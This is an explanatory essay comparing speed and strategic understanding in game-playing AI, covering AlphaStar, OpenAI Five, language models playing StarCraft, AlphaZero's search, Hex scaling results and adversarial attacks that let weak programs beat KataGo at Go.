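This version played anonymously on the game's European servers against people who had agreed to take part. It won 61 of its last 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, ranking above 99.8% of active players. Its bursts were now slower than people's. As Zerg, it averaged about as many effective actions per minute as people did (211 against 205), but its peak was 823 and theirs was 4,166, a rate that surely came from holding down keys.

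The slower AlphaStar's best rating was 6,275, with Protoss. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his recent games with his usual race, so the slower AlphaStar was about as strong as the professional the faster version had beaten 5–0. Comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because TLO had lost with an unfamiliar race, and the slower AlphaStar also had to use the camera and play on four maps instead of one.

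TLO said that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman. His opinion matters, but he also advised the project and co-wrote the paper. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some people who studied the recordings still saw actions that would be extremely hard, if not impossible, for a person. One reason may be that AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, while people have to assign units to groups beforehand.

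### The case for DeepMind

Fast StarCraft programs had existed for years without playing well, so speed was clearly not enough. Vinyals and colleagues point out that earlier programs could give tens of thousands of commands a minute, and some could see the whole map, yet none had beaten even a strong amateur. Irpan makes the same point and thinks critics undervalued AlphaStar's judgement about when to advance or retreat.

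Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits, all on one map and for less time than the final AlphaStar. They rated each agent on an Elo scale on which a program that never acts scores zero.

| Limit, compared with the normal one | Actions allowed in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
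| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and removing it made the agent weaker. The researchers suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting micro and learned fewer strategies. The top row is also good evidence for DeepMind. An agent with about 26 actions a minute is slower than almost any person who plays the game, yet it rated far above the built-in elite opponent. That opponent scored 603, and DeepMind puts it at about the level of a player in Gold, the third-lowest of the seven leagues.

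The paper converts ratings into expected results with a formula that uses e where the chess formula uses 10, so a given rating gap implies a smaller difference in win rate than it would in chess. By that formula, the agent with no limit would win about 41 games in 100 against the agent with the normal limit, and the 10% agent would win about 27.

The experiment shows that training can produce good play at very low speed, which many of the critics had doubted. But the agents played against other programs, which don't misclick or lose track of a battle as people can, so the results don't measure how much speed helps against a person and don't settle what happened in December.

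### Weaknesses that remained

Equalising speed also made AlphaStar's other faults easier to see. Korzekwa looked at recordings from players who believed they had faced AlphaStar online. In these games, it trapped its own units with buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that weren't working. Skilled players rarely make these mistakes. Dave Churchill, a researcher who studies StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered before. MaNa praised the new limits but said he could still spot weaknesses.

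Because AlphaStar played anonymously, few people had the chance to look for a weakness, test it and use it again. Vinyals and colleagues say their test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated play. In Go, researchers later trained programs specifically to find such weaknesses in much stronger players.

In early November, visitors to the BlizzCon games convention could play AlphaStar openly, and *Take That, Humans!* describes them queuing to play and losing. Serral also played it there, but his games are poorly documented. In a forum thread started by franzji (2019), posters citing TLO's tweets say that AlphaStar won 4–1 and that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his usual keys. They disagree about which races the two sides played. A professional without his usual keys is slower than normal, so the result is weak evidence of who had the better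 strategy.

### OpenAI Five and reaction time

Dota 2 is also a real-time game, in which two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Reaction time matters more than APM because each player controls mainly one character, called a hero.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe OpenAI Five in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The system used five copies of one network, one for each hero. It could act 7.5 times a second and reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. They compare this with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, and say that reliable figures for professional players are hard to find.

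A gap of 33 milliseconds is small, but the averages are misleading here too. OpenAI Five's reaction time stayed the same whatever was happening in the game, and it received all the visible information at every step. A person may be looking at another part of the map, or may have to click on something to learn its condition. Irpan describes a showcase match in which one human player chose a hero called Axe and planned to teleport in among the enemy and force them to attack him. The plan was useless because OpenAI Five disabled Axe the instant he arrived, every time, which people couldn't be expected to do consistently.

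OpenAI also simplified the strategic side of the game. The system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes. Each game has ten different heroes, so this pool allows 19,448 combinations, compared with roughly 89 trillion for the full pool. The match rules left out items that let a player control several units at once, and human-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought equipment.

The choice of heroes could outweigh speed. In August 2018 an earlier version of the system won a best-of-three match against a team of very strong players. OpenAI (2018) reports that the human team won the third game, after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the system. A bad line-up would hurt any team, so this loss is weak evidence of how well the system understood the game.

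On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. OpenAI then let anyone play it for four days, partly to find out how exploitable it was. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how visitors at an event had already found ways to confuse an earlier program, which had beaten top professionals in one-on-one games. One way was to repeatedly lure the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player until dozens were following.

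OpenAI Five did much better, winning 7,215 of 7,257 public games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins, but the win rate is still 99% without them.

The 42 losses were unevenly spread among 29 of the 3,193 teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten times and three others won three games in a row. If every team had a 1% chance in every game, three wins in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. So these teams were either far better than the rest or had found something that worked repeatedly. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the first team to win as Alpha Red, professionals from Thailand, so skill is at least part of the explanation. According to GamesBeat, OpenAI planned to use the games to study how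 far the system made large-scale decisions and how far it relied on snap judgement, so its win over the world champions had not settled that question.

After OpenAI Five's match with OG, Berner and colleagues trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using the same network design. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Since both had essentially the same interface, Rerun must have won mostly by choosing better actions, though some of those choices may have involved timing within a fight rather than strategy.

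In the other experiment, the researchers took a trained agent and changed how far ahead its training counted rewards. The original horizon was about three minutes, and agents that continued training with horizons of six to twelve minutes became stronger. Reflexes work in fractions of a second, so at least some of the skill lay in actions that paid off much later. Those actions need not have come from an explicit plan, since training can also produce habits that pay off ten minutes later.

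The paper doesn't test how well OpenAI Five would play under new rules without further training. When OpenAI switched to a newer version of the game eight days before the match with OG, it adapted the existing network and continued training it.

### Why speed can't simply be subtracted

Speed changes which strategies are good, so a player's strength can't be divided into separate points for speed and strategy. This means we can't measure strategy by taking away the speed and seeing what is left.

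In December, AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, which are available early, shoot from a distance and can instantly jump a short way. Players don't usually build large numbers of them for long, because a tougher unit, the Immortal, beats them. But a player with fast, precise control can pull each damaged Stalker out of danger while the others keep firing. In the fourth game, AlphaStar did this until it had destroyed all of MaNa's Immortals. Irpan suspects that an army with so many Stalkers may work only with superhuman control.

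Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a player has two plans and wins this many games in 100 against the same opponents:

| | Human control | Superhuman control |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed army | 50 | 70 |
| Massed Stalkers | 30 | 90 |

Superhuman control adds 20 wins with a mixed army and 60 with massed Stalkers. If the player always picks the better plan, it adds 40, because the player switches from the mixed army to Stalkers. All three answers are correct, so there is no single answer to how many of the 90 wins are due to speed.

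The same numbers show why a speed limit can mislead. Stalkers were the right choice at the fast player's original speed. If a tester limits its speed after training, it will still build Stalkers and win 30 games, and the tester may conclude that it has no grasp of strategy. If it trains again under the limit, it may learn to use a mixed army and win 50. A good test should therefore let the player retrain under the limit. Vinyals and colleagues did something similar by training a separate agent for each limit, which is fairer than slowing down a finished one.

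It's also hard to say where execution stops and strategy begins. AlphaStar's 41 commands in five seconds included decisions about which Stalker to save and whether to keep fighting. A person with more time might have made the same decisions, or worse ones. Vinyals and colleagues justify limits by arguing that the game's designers had human speed in mind, so without limits it becomes a different game.

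### Leaving the clicking to scripts

Ma, Mi and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, tried the opposite design, in which a language model chooses the plan and fixed scripts carry it out. Their system, TextStarCraft II, turns the game state into text that lists resources, units, buildings, research and whatever the player can see of the enemy. It combines several observations into one summary to avoid running the model on every frame. The model describes the situation, works out what the opponent seems to be doing and writes a list of decisions, such as building a defensive structure or attacking the enemy base. Another program extracts the commands and queues them. Scripts then decide where each building goes and which enemy each unit attacks.

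Every model uses the same scripts, so one model can't outscore another by clicking faster. Against the fifth of the game's ten difficulty levels, GPT-4 Turbo won 12 games out of 20, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3. These models are several generations old, so the scores don't show what current ones could do. With 20 games each, the one-win difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 isn't meaningful.

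The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-3.5 never won at the fifth level with a simple prompt, but it won half its games with a longer one that led it through analysing the situation and planning. The longer prompt may have helped the model apply strategy it had already learned, or the people who wrote it may have supplied some of the strategy.

Ma and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on records of GPT-3.5's games, leaving out the written reasoning, and had it play people in real time. It won all ten games against a beginner and five of ten against a Gold player, and lost all ten to a Grandmaster and all ten to a professional. The researchers describe this as strategic ability comparable to a Gold player's. But scripts did the fighting, so the results depend on both the model's plans and the scripts' control. The model's plans may have been better than the Gold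 player's if the scripts had worse control than the player, or worse if the scripts had better control. The models trained this way mostly won by mass-producing Stalkers.

The researchers argue that their system is more rational than AlphaStar. In one of their examples, AlphaStar fails to build defences against an air raid. In another, a language model predicts from its opponent's buildings that an early attack is likely, and orders defences in time. Its written analysis makes the choice easy to follow, which is an advantage over AlphaStar. But these are selected examples, and AlphaStar reached the top league while the language model played at about Gold level. The written analysis also doesn't prove that the model chose its moves for the reasons it gave. A tester could check this by changing one fact in the summary, such as removing the enemy building that pointed to an early attack, and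 seeing whether the decision changed.

Even when scripts execute the model's plans, a plan's success can still depend on how well it is executed. If the scripts handle Stalkers well and more complicated units badly, a model that mostly builds Stalkers will win more often than one with a cleverer plan that the scripts can't carry out.

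## Is thinking faster the same as understanding more?

Chess and Go players take turns, so issuing commands quickly, as AlphaStar does, does not help. But a fast machine can still examine more positions before each move. Some people think the strength it gains this way reflects only more of the same thinking, while others think that enough of the same thinking becomes better thinking.

### Fewer positions, better judgement

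A program that looks ahead has to stop somewhere and estimate who is better off in the position it has reached. This estimate is called an *evaluation*. The program can improve by reaching more positions or by evaluating them better. Deep Blue and the 2016 version of Stockfish, then the champion among chess programs, both combined enormous speed with evaluations written by people. AlphaZero learned its evaluation by playing against itself.

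Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), had AlphaZero and Stockfish play 1,000 games of chess, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of about 57%.

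AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. According to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. The result was similar in shogi (Japanese chess), where AlphaZero won 46% of its games against a champion program while using a hundredth of its opponent's time.

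Good judgement can clearly make up for examining far fewer positions. But comparing position counts makes AlphaZero look more efficient than it was, because its neural network did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish did. Each program used 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's specialised chips. People examine even fewer positions. Demis Hassabis told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 per decision, though nobody knows how much work the brain does on each one.

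The two designs have since become more similar. Stockfish still relies on fast search, but *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that Stockfish's developers have added a neural network to improve how it evaluates positions.

### What search adds to one network

Stockfish and AlphaZero differ in so many ways that their match can't show how much search adds to playing strength. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, allows a cleaner comparison because DeepMind tested the same network with and without search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered both versions in a tournament with several older programs (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). The version without search played whichever move the network gave the highest probability, and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The version with search, given five seconds per move,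 reached 5,185.

The gap is 2,130 points, so the expected score of the version without search is:

1/(1 + 10^(2130/400)) = 1/(1 + 10^5.325) ≈ 1/211,000

The rating formula predicts that it would score about one point in 211,000 games. Nobody played that many, and the ratings link the two versions partly through programs of intermediate strength, so the exact figure means little beyond "almost never". The formula works well for smaller rating gaps. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a separate 100-game match between them.

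Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network was rated well above AlphaGo Lee (3,739), the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

The network learns nothing during a search, since its parameters stay fixed. If understanding lies in the network, the two versions understand Go equally well, although one would almost never beat the other. It seems more natural to attribute understanding to the whole program, including its search, but then five extra seconds of search can add understanding.

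The search also depends on the network. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly plays out lines on an internal board, and at each step it picks the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the program has reached through that move so far. P is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N is the total number of visits to moves from this position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The program tries moves with a high P early. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

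Training then puts the results of the search back into the network. For example, the network might give a safe move 60%, an invasion 30% and a third move 10%. After 1,600 simulated lines, the search has visited the safe move 400 times, the invasion 1,120 times and the third move 80 times. The training algorithm adjusts the network towards those proportions, 25%, 70% and 5%, and adjusts its evaluation towards the game's actual result. In a similar position, the network will now give the invasion the highest probability before any search, and the next search can start from there. After 29 million games of this, the rating "without search" depended heavily on earlier search.

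### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to copy a search program's judgement directly. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The roughly 15 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and chooses the best.

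The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search. One wrong move counted as a failure. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network was not just recalling them.

Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people resign lost games while programs play on. The last reason matters because networks trained this way are bad at finishing games. In one game, the smallest of the three main networks could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that needed five. Since the networks keep no record of their plans, they may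 switch to another line on the next move, and they sometimes fail to win a won game. To prevent this, the researchers used a little search to help the networks finish, letting Stockfish choose the move when a network rated each of its top five moves more than 99% likely to win and Stockfish agreed.

They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same method, each with and without search.

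| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2,711 |

The first two programs used only their policies in the column without search, and simulated 400 lines per move in the other. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates is 412 points below Stockfish, so it would score about 9% against it. A network can learn much of what search finds, but this one didn't learn all of it, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a bigger one would.

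Another result from the tournament shows that playing strength depends on more than the amount of search. Stockfish was rated 2,711 when it had 50 milliseconds for each legal move and 2,935 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time was roughly the same, because a position has about 30 legal moves. The first version probably did worse because it had to spend as long on terrible moves as on good ones, while the second could concentrate on the promising ones.

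Sometimes looking further ahead hardly helps. In a chess fortress, one side has more pieces but no way to break through. A program can follow line after line, still have more pieces at the end of each, and wrongly evaluate the position as winning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which one of Leela's networks finds the only move that reaches a draw and evaluates the position as drawn. That looks more like grasping what matters in the position than counting pieces, although the network may have looked ahead internally. Researchers have found signs of this in other chess networks.

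### Paying for search in advance

If training can replace search, it should be possible to measure how much training replaces a given amount of search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and played the versions against each other.

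On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. For example, a program that needed 450 units per move would need 30 after ten times the training, and 2 after a hundred times. This tradeoff ends when the program no longer looks ahead at all.

Jones was surprised that computation during play could so easily replace computation in training, having expected it to be much less valuable. Jones suggests this is because search during play has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

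When Jones increased a given network's search from 1 to 512 positions per move, its strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar effects of training computation in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. The same odds appear in a game with no strategy, where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, the first is twice as likely to have the highest. Jones suggests that skill at Hex might similarly consist of having a larger pool of strategies to pick from, but says the match may be a coincidence.

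All of these programs trained on the game they were tested on, so the results don't show that search and training remain interchangeable when the rules change. A program that searches using the new rules can calculate their consequences without retraining, while a policy trained on the old rules would still choose moves suited to the old game. In that case, search might look more like understanding than the policy's quick judgement does.

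### Is the difference one of kind?

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thinks that speed alone would never be enough for greater understanding. He calls a mind like ours that merely runs much faster "weak superhumanity". He thinks "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, though he finds it hard to say how. As an illustration, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

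The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence, in the same summary, can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and it need not be any faster at the work they can do. Speed alone could still achieve a lot. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom calculates that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

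A chess program that examined every line of play could look only about four moves further ahead if it ran a million times faster, because looking four moves ahead already means examining about 810,000 positions. Real programs gain more because they skip most lines, but choosing which lines to skip takes good judgement.

On the other side, chess is finite, so a program with unlimited time could follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly, with no judgement beyond the rules for who has won. Hutter's AIXI, the agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, extends the same idea to every environment. One participant in the reading group argues that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computer program by hand, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is just radically faster than we are.

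Another participant replies with the example of a monkey that has an immensely fast computer. The monkey may know that it wants bananas but not which program would get them. Similarly, the person with the paper can follow the right procedure if somebody supplies it but may never think of it alone. A person could in principle try every possible procedure, but the number of procedures grows too quickly with their length for this to work in practice.

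A further comment suggests how experiments could distinguish faster thinking from greater understanding. A speed increase makes every task quicker by the same factor, while a better method can suddenly bring a particular task within reach. By that test, improvement at Hex looks like a matter of degree. Jones found that strength rose smoothly with computation, without the sudden jumps that might have meant a program had hit on a key insight. Jones adds that this may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. Speed can also improve quality, for example when a researcher uses the extra time to repeat an experiment and so makes fewer errors.

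Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other, since a fast enough mind could spend its time designing a better one. The two forms differ in what they can do directly, which is what a test measures.

The case for treating the difference as one of degree is strong for board games, where the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, but much weaker for a border crisis. In the invented dispute between Arland and Belmark, an adviser who wrongly believes that Arland means to invade can consider a million responses, all based on the same mistake. More time helps only if the adviser uses some of it to question the belief or gather new evidence, and evidence about a government's intentions may take weeks to arrive however fast the adviser thinks.

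### Setting the experts a time limit

AI researcher Richard Ngo uses time as a measure of difficulty. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as recognising objects and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would also have to beat them at learning the rules of new games, and a one-day AGI at becoming proficient at those games and negotiating business deals. A one-month AGI would also have to beat them at carrying out medium-term plans, such as founding a company.

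The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo deliberately leaves open how long the machine takes and how many copies of it run. He thinks the right measure might be the share of the world's computing power the machine uses, but expects this to matter little, because a system that can do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share. His scale therefore measures what a system can do, regardless of how fast it does it.

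One commenter objects that t doesn't count the years an expert has spent learning. The physicist Edward Witten can answer a hard question about string theory in one second because of work he did long before anybody asked. A grandmaster's one-second move is similar. It is a human version of Jones's exchange, in which long training replaces thought during the game. Ngo replies that it is unfair to choose questions about exactly what one expert has been studying. If the work took a month, he says, the right comparison is to have the machine do that month of work.

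The commenter also doubts that all one-month tasks are equally hard for a machine. Following a very long story takes a person a month. Working out how a strange new device behaves might take just as long, but it also requires building new concepts. Ngo agrees that such tasks won't all become possible at once, though he expects them to come closer together than people would otherwise think. A long strategy game therefore doesn't necessarily require deep strategic understanding, since a month-long simulated war could consist of routine supply orders.

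### Strength as a curve

Testers can separate a system's quick judgement from what it gains with more time by measuring its strength at several time limits. In the invented results below, two programs, Cedar and Elm, play the same opponents, whose thinking time stays fixed.

| Thinking time per move | Cedar's rating | Elm's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,300 | 1,600 |
| 1 second | 2,500 | 2,300 |
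| 10 seconds | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| 100 seconds | 2,560 | 2,750 |

Cedar and Elm would look equal in a test that allowed ten seconds. But Cedar gets most of its strength from its first evaluation of a position, while Elm relies on search and is still improving at ten seconds. Which one plays better therefore depends on how much time they have. The same was true of AlphaZero and Stockfish. AlphaZero was stronger with equal time, but Stockfish was stronger when it had 30 times as much.

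A curve alone can't show which program understands the game. Cedar's quick judgement might come from a grasp of what matters or from a large store of familiar patterns. To find out, the tester would have to change a rule and measure both curves again. If Cedar's starting rating fell sharply but recovered with a few seconds of search, its quick judgements were probably specific to the old rules, though its evaluation still worked. If extra time no longer helped either, the evaluation had probably failed too.

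A language model can use more time by writing longer reasoning before it moves, so a tester could limit the length of that reasoning and plot a curve in the same way. The commenter on Ngo's post guessed in 2023 that if GPT-4 couldn't answer a string theory question in five minutes, it couldn't answer it in a thousand years, which would make its curve flat. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so that guess is a poor guide to current models. The tester would also need to record how the model uses the extra time, since a model that can run code may use it to run a search program, as Claude Opus 5 often did on the Witness puzzles.

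People's performance also depends on how long they have to think, and a human baseline usually measures it at only one time limit. The grandmaster-level rating of Ruoss and colleagues' network comes from blitz chess, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The network needs no extra time to play its best move, but its opponents would have played better with an hour.

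## Why can weak opponents beat superhuman game players?

Extra thinking time makes a Go program stronger against most opponents, but even a program that plays far above the best people can lose to a weak player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that plays about as well as a human novice but won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

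### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacker, a network that started with random parameters, by having it play against a copy of KataGo whose parameters stayed fixed. They trained the attacker only on its own moves. It could therefore adapt to KataGo, while KataGo couldn't learn from its losses.

The attacker's one privilege was that it could run KataGo's network on any position. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It couldn't read or change KataGo's parameters, and in the game itself it could only place stones or pass.

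An attacker that starts as a random network loses every game to a superhuman opponent, which makes learning slow. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. (A visit is one step of the search, which usually adds one position.) The strongest attacker needed about a million training games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and used 14% as much computation.

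### Did it win only on a technicality?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group is dead if its owner can't prevent its capture, and alive if the opponent can't capture it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

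The first version of the paper, from November 2022, described a different attack. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones around the rest of the board. KataGo passed, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, an empty area with enemy stones in it counts for neither player, so KataGo scored no points for most of the board. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search.

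Wang and colleagues say that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, with its options for human-style play switched off. Some readers had suspected that it was only following human custom and had lost on a technicality, because people would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them before counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

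That answers the charge of unfairness, but a premature pass is still little evidence of how well KataGo understands a fight. The trick also stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker against this version, it learned to win by capturing stones, which doesn't depend on the scoring rule. The new attack worked just as well after they removed the ban on passing.

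### The ring

Wang and colleagues describe one of these games move by move. The attacker, playing White, opens so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, White starts a small square group that any good player would call dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the black stones eventually join into a ring. Over more than 100 moves, White encloses the ring from outside, leaving it between the small white group and a wall of white stones.

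KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move at any time before White's move 189, and a player with a few months' experience might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. On a ring, the information would keep circling, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate a doomed group as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but left the best move and the safety and liberties of every group the same. A sound evaluation should hardly have changed, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This result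 fits Wu's explanation but doesn't prove it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any person with more than 128 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. More search helps, but slowly. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions it had misplayed with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

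### Who can beat whom

One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, beat the attacker playing both black and white. The attacker then played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much. So the attacker beats KataGo but loses to novices, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat novices.

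Elo ratings cannot describe this circular pattern of wins, because the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, while its games on the server correspond to a rating far below KataGo's.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the same server without help from a computer. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy.

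The attacking program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though even a few wins by a novice-level player against programs this strong are remarkable. Pelrine had learned the general idea and could adapt it to a new opponent, while the attacker may have learned something closer to a routine for beating KataGo.

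### Attempts to fix it

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Within months the original attacker could hardly win. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for much longer and included more kinds of ring. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, a far larger share than in Wu's defence.

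The third defence was a different type of network. All the vulnerable programs probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore have trouble with a large ring. The researchers used only self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays as well as the best human players.

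| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
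| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then can't capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it has the information it needs to avoid the mistake.

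The defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues could easily protect a program against an attacker that no longer changed, but a new attacker always found a way to beat it, usually with another ring. People find some of these rings about equally difficult, but the defended programs handled one kind and lost to another.

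In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the attack's estimated chance of success was 24% against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. But they used stored games, not a newly trained attacker. The original attacker also won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits, yet a retrained attacker won 78% even when the transformer used far more visits.

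Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. It may have left all these programs with a way of judging groups that fails when a group forms a ring.

### Does this show that KataGo doesn't understand Go?

A program's loss to a specially trained opponent proves little about how well it understands the game. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, nobody can play it perfectly, and any imperfect player has some weakness. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) finds that even in Connect Four and Chomp, which are much smaller games, programs with strong results keep missing moves that perfect play requires. A player can understand a game very well and still miss a move that only a perfect player would find.

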